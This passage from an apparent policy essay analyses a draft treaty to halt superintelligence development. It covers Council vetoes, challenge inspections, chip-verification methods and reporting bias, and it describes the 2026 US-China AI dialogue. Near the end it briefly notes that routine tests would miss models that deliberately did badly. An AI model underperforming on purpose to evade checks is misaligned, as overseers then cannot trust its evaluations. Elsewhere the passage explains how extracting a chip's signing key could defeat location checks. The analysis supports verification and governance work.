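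| An alleged violation | Raise it with the accused, which must explain itself within five days | The explanation, and whatever the Council considers appropriate | The United States and China, by agreement |
| A change to the treaty | Suggest one, and attend a review conference every three years | The proposed text and the reasons for it | The United States and China, by agreement |

The research division is the only body in which every member has a seat, and the draft contains no voting rule for it. Members could also help count chips as governments move them into declared buildings, because the article on that monitoring assigns it to "Parties", not only to the United States and China.

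The technical body would have no spies or satellites. Under Article X, members' own intelligence services would give it information, as they do for the IAEA. Scher and colleagues think it would be unprecedented to give an international body an intelligence service strong enough to reassure governments. They also think it is unnecessary, because states that fear superintelligence will spy on each other anyway.

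The same article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing so that each can run its own verification. No other member has this right, whereas under the nuclear test ban treaty all 187 signatories can get the raw recordings.

This rule would also discourage third states from reporting. If Brazil's intelligence service told the technical body about a hidden data centre in Nevada, the body would have to tell the American government. Beijing would likewise receive a Chinese engineer's report of a secret project. The draft protects informants' names, but a detailed account of a small project may identify the person who gave it.

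An engineer could avoid this by reporting to a single government. The draft covers people who report to any member, and members must offer them asylum. A state with little or no intelligence service might therefore gain a first-hand witness it could question itself.

### A veto for the accused

Any member may ask for a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. The Council must approve the request, and the host must then open the site within 24 hours of the decision. The draft makes no exception to the approval rule when the target is a Council member, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites.

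Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a very different voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

The Council would also decide whether a state had broken the treaty. It could order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. It could not find against the United States or China without that government's consent, but a finding against any other state would need only the agreement of the two powers. Each could protect its friends, so in practice the states most exposed would be those with no patron on the Council. Such findings would be partisan by the swap test, because the Council would condemn one state and spare another that had a patron on the same evidence.

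The draft's rules on the use of force have the same gap. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence of a banned project may, as a last resort, sabotage it by hacking, seize its chips or bomb it. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but need not publish its evidence. Other members promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, and either the United States or China could block criticism of its own attack.

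A dissatisfied member would gain little by leaving the treaty. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain a legitimate target if it later tried to build superintelligence.

### Two other designs

Two reports on verification describe evidence that outsiders could examine more easily. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation, set out six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips over several months:

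- security features inside the chips that log what they have done;
- taps on the cables between chips;
- power meters and other sensors attached to the machines;
- programmes that encourage staff to report violations;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three tasks: finding the chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and proving that evaluators have tested the right model. It is mainly about how Washington and Beijing could check each other. Aaron Scher worked on both this report and the draft treaty, so they are not independent opinions.

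Some of their methods would work equally well for a third state. To find out where a chip is, servers in several countries could send it messages and time its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so

distance ≤ 300 km × (reply time in milliseconds) / 2

A chip that answers in 2 milliseconds is within 300 km of the server. An owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so each quick answer sets a firm limit on the chip's distance, and several servers can narrow down its position. Any government could run one of the servers and do the arithmetic itself, much as Kazakhstan hosts a seismic station. The weakness is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. An owner who extracted that key could put it in another machine near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

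Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to test a model without the developer handing it over. The model and the test both run in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The developer never sees the questions, and the tester never sees the model's weights. A digital fingerprint shows whether the tested model is the one the company trained or put on sale. If a treaty let Kenya approve code alongside the great powers, Kenyan testers could put in their own tasks and read the score. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined national agency, and evaluators can't yet measure many of the properties that matter.

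The next table combines the two reports with the draft treaty.

| Evidence | What a dependent state could do with it | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite images and public records | Buy and read them | Available, but only a supplement |
| An engineer who reports a violation | Question the person, if he or she comes to that state | Available |
| A count of chips in a building | Send its own counters, if the treaty admits them | Available |
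| Staff interviews | Attend, if the treaty allows; in the draft the United States and China conduct them | Available |
| Intercepts and agents' reports | Ask the owner to vouch for them | Available |
| A chip's reply time | Run a server and check the distance | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Cable taps and power sensors | Help to vet the devices and read their verdict | Needs unsolved technical problems fixed |
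| A test inside a sealed chip | Supply tasks and read the score | Needs stronger security and better tests |

Much of the evidence that a dependent state could check with its own instruments would come from methods still being researched. Baker and colleagues say that methods relying on staff and spies could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They list national intelligence as harder for third parties to verify. If governments signed a halt soon, other members would mostly rely on what people said, and often on their trust in the government that relayed it.

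The six methods are also less independent for a state that learns of their results secondhand. Washington might have an intercept, an interview and a defector, all gathered separately. If Uruguay heard about all three in one American briefing, it would be relying on a single source for its belief that they existed and agreed.

### Four reports to one

The record can favor one side even if none of this evidence is forged and every report is honest. Suppose laboratories in the United States and in China each cross a capability threshold five times while a treaty is in force. American agencies detect and report four of the Chinese crossings, and China reports one of the American ones. The record then shows four violations by China and one by the United States, although their conduct was the same.

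A careful dependent state might check all five reports, find them true and support all five findings, passing the swap test each time. Yet if each finding stopped the offender's training for three months, Chinese laboratories would lose a year and American ones three months. The bias comes from reports that nobody filed, so states cannot remove it by voting on the filed ones.

The state could correct the record if it knew how much each power reports. The estimated number of crossings is the number reported divided by the share reported:

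- China: 4 / 0.8 = 5
- United States: 1 / 0.2 = 5

But both powers keep their detection rates secret. A state that assumed each reports half of the crossings that happen would estimate eight Chinese crossings and two American ones, and conclude that China was four times as bad.

Better satellites are one possible reason for the gap. A government might also withhold evidence to protect an agent, to use as leverage before a summit, or because its own laboratories are in the same position. Chinese agencies may have the easier task in some years, because American companies publish a good deal about their own models' misbehaviour and the American press and courts reveal more.

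A treaty could reduce the damage by making every finding halt everyone's training. That would remove the four-to-one penalty. It would also make a government more hesitant to report, since the report would halt training at its own laboratories too.

### Three ways to correct the record

One possible remedy, already in the draft treaty, is to require both powers to confirm a finding. A second is to give every member the right to demand a test, and a third is to give more votes to states without frontier laboratories. The following table shows the results of applying each remedy to the same ten crossings, averaged over many repetitions.

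| Rule | Chinese crossings on record | American crossings on record |
|---|---|---|
| Findings follow the reports | 4 | 1 |
| Both powers must confirm, and the accused admits a quarter of the true charges | 1 | 0.25 |
| Members can also demand tests of 20 models from each side | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Testers examine every declared model | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| States without laboratories get extra votes, and accept every true report | 4 | 1 |

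Requiring joint confirmation guards very well against false charges. Suppose an accused power admits a quarter of the true charges and one in a thousand of the false ones. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 250, which would raise a state's confidence in a charge from 10% to about 97%. But almost nine of the ten crossings would go unrecorded, and the few on record would still be four against China for every one against the United States. If neither power ever admitted anything, the record would show no crossings by either and would look fair. The rule would also miss any crossing that both governments preferred to keep quiet, perhaps because each had a project of its own to protect.

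A right to demand tests gives members evidence that does not come from an accuser. The third row assumes that each power's developers train 50 notable models, that members choose 20 of them at random, and that testers catch a crossing in 80% of the models that have made one. The tests then have a 32% chance of catching each unreported crossing, which roughly halves the imbalance. They would also help members judge how complete the accusers' reports were. If random tests found two American crossings and China had reported neither, other members would learn that China's reports were incomplete.

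However, states may be reluctant to use such a right. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for a challenge inspection. One reason may be that a small state would expect retaliation for demanding a search of an American laboratory, as Washington's treatment of Yemen after its 1990 vote suggests. A great power could also pass its tips to a friendly state and let that state make the demand, which would bring back the selective pattern.

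Routine testing of every declared model would avoid both difficulties because nobody would have to make an accusation. In the example, it brings the two records almost level. Article XIII of the draft treaty already allows the technical body to test declared models, so the text would need little change. Routine tests would still miss models that a government had hidden and models that deliberately did badly.

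Giving extra votes to states without frontier laboratories changes nothing in the example, because the voters still see four reports and one. The rule would address conflicts of interest and end the two-power veto. It would also lower the amount of evidence needed, because states that lose little from a needless halt can support one at a lower probability of danger. This lower threshold seems defensible when those states would suffer most from a dangerous model and earn nothing from a safe one.

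The weighting would not make voters neutral, however. NATO members without a frontier laboratory backed the IAEA resolutions on Iran as steadily as the United States did. States would also have more reason to buy the heavier votes. And members would argue over the list, since France, South Korea and others have developers that might or might not count as frontier laboratories.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

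The two governments are now discussing AI directly, though on a much smaller scale than the draft treaty proposes. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations. When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that week, he and President Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

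At that point Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described more practical aims in a speech on 10 November. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

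Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it said that Xi had said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

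Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards. Asked what these would be, he said the two had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The next day he announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application.

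None of these announcements mentions a capability threshold, a stop to training or a way to check compliance. As of 21 November 2026, neither government had announced any halt, and no conditional halt was in force anywhere. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

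Other governments have no announced role in the dialogue or the incident channel. The channel could still help them, because the United States and China are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack if they talk. But it would not help other states judge an accusation. If a Chinese laboratory had an accident and Beijing told Washington, the American government could decide whether to tell anyone else. Each side could also offer to stay silent about the other's crossings in return for the same favour.

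### What the United States rejects

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration has said much the same since, and Trump's phrase "the two of us" is consistent with that position.

The draft treaty would suit this policy in that the United States could veto the technical body, dismiss its head and block any finding against itself, so no international majority could give orders to an American company. But the treaty goes far beyond what Washington has been willing to discuss. Chinese inspectors would sit in American data centres and could refuse permission for mid-sized training runs, while larger ones would be illegal. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against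 "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this is unlikely to cap its own developers. It would also watch keenly for Chinese crossings, which is one side of the four-to-one example.

Washington would find it even harder to accept a treaty that gave other members real votes. Supporters of the two-power design can fairly argue that a weaker treaty that includes both powers may do more good than a fairer one without them.

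### Can anyone else enforce a halt?

Scher and colleagues defend the narrow Council partly by pointing to its members' power. The United States and China host most frontier AI development, and together they could use benefits or sanctions to bring in nearly every other state. A body in which few members must agree can also change its rules quickly when the technology changes. On this view, a vote for Uruguay would be only symbolic, because Uruguay could not stop a training run in Texas or Shenzhen whatever it thought of the evidence.

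The United States and China could not sustain a halt by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both paused without global enforcement, another country would catch up, probably in a couple of years. The two powers would need other governments to control chip sales, open data centres to inspectors and join sanctions. A government that doubts a finding can delay all of these steps.

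Some of those governments have considerable bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the main processors for AI chips, and two or three companies, the largest of them South Korean, dominate the specialized memory used with them. The draft allows states with "specific leverage" to be added to the Council. The Netherlands or South Korea could ask for a seat, or at least for the same unfiltered data that Washington and Beijing receive, before letting inspectors into its factories.

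Most dependent states make nothing that the two powers need. Their leverage would come from acting together, for instance by refusing to apply sanctions until members other than the accuser had seen the evidence. They could judge whether a halt is due without being able to enforce one. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no army, judged the Niger letters and the aluminium tubes better than the governments with the power to invade Iraq.
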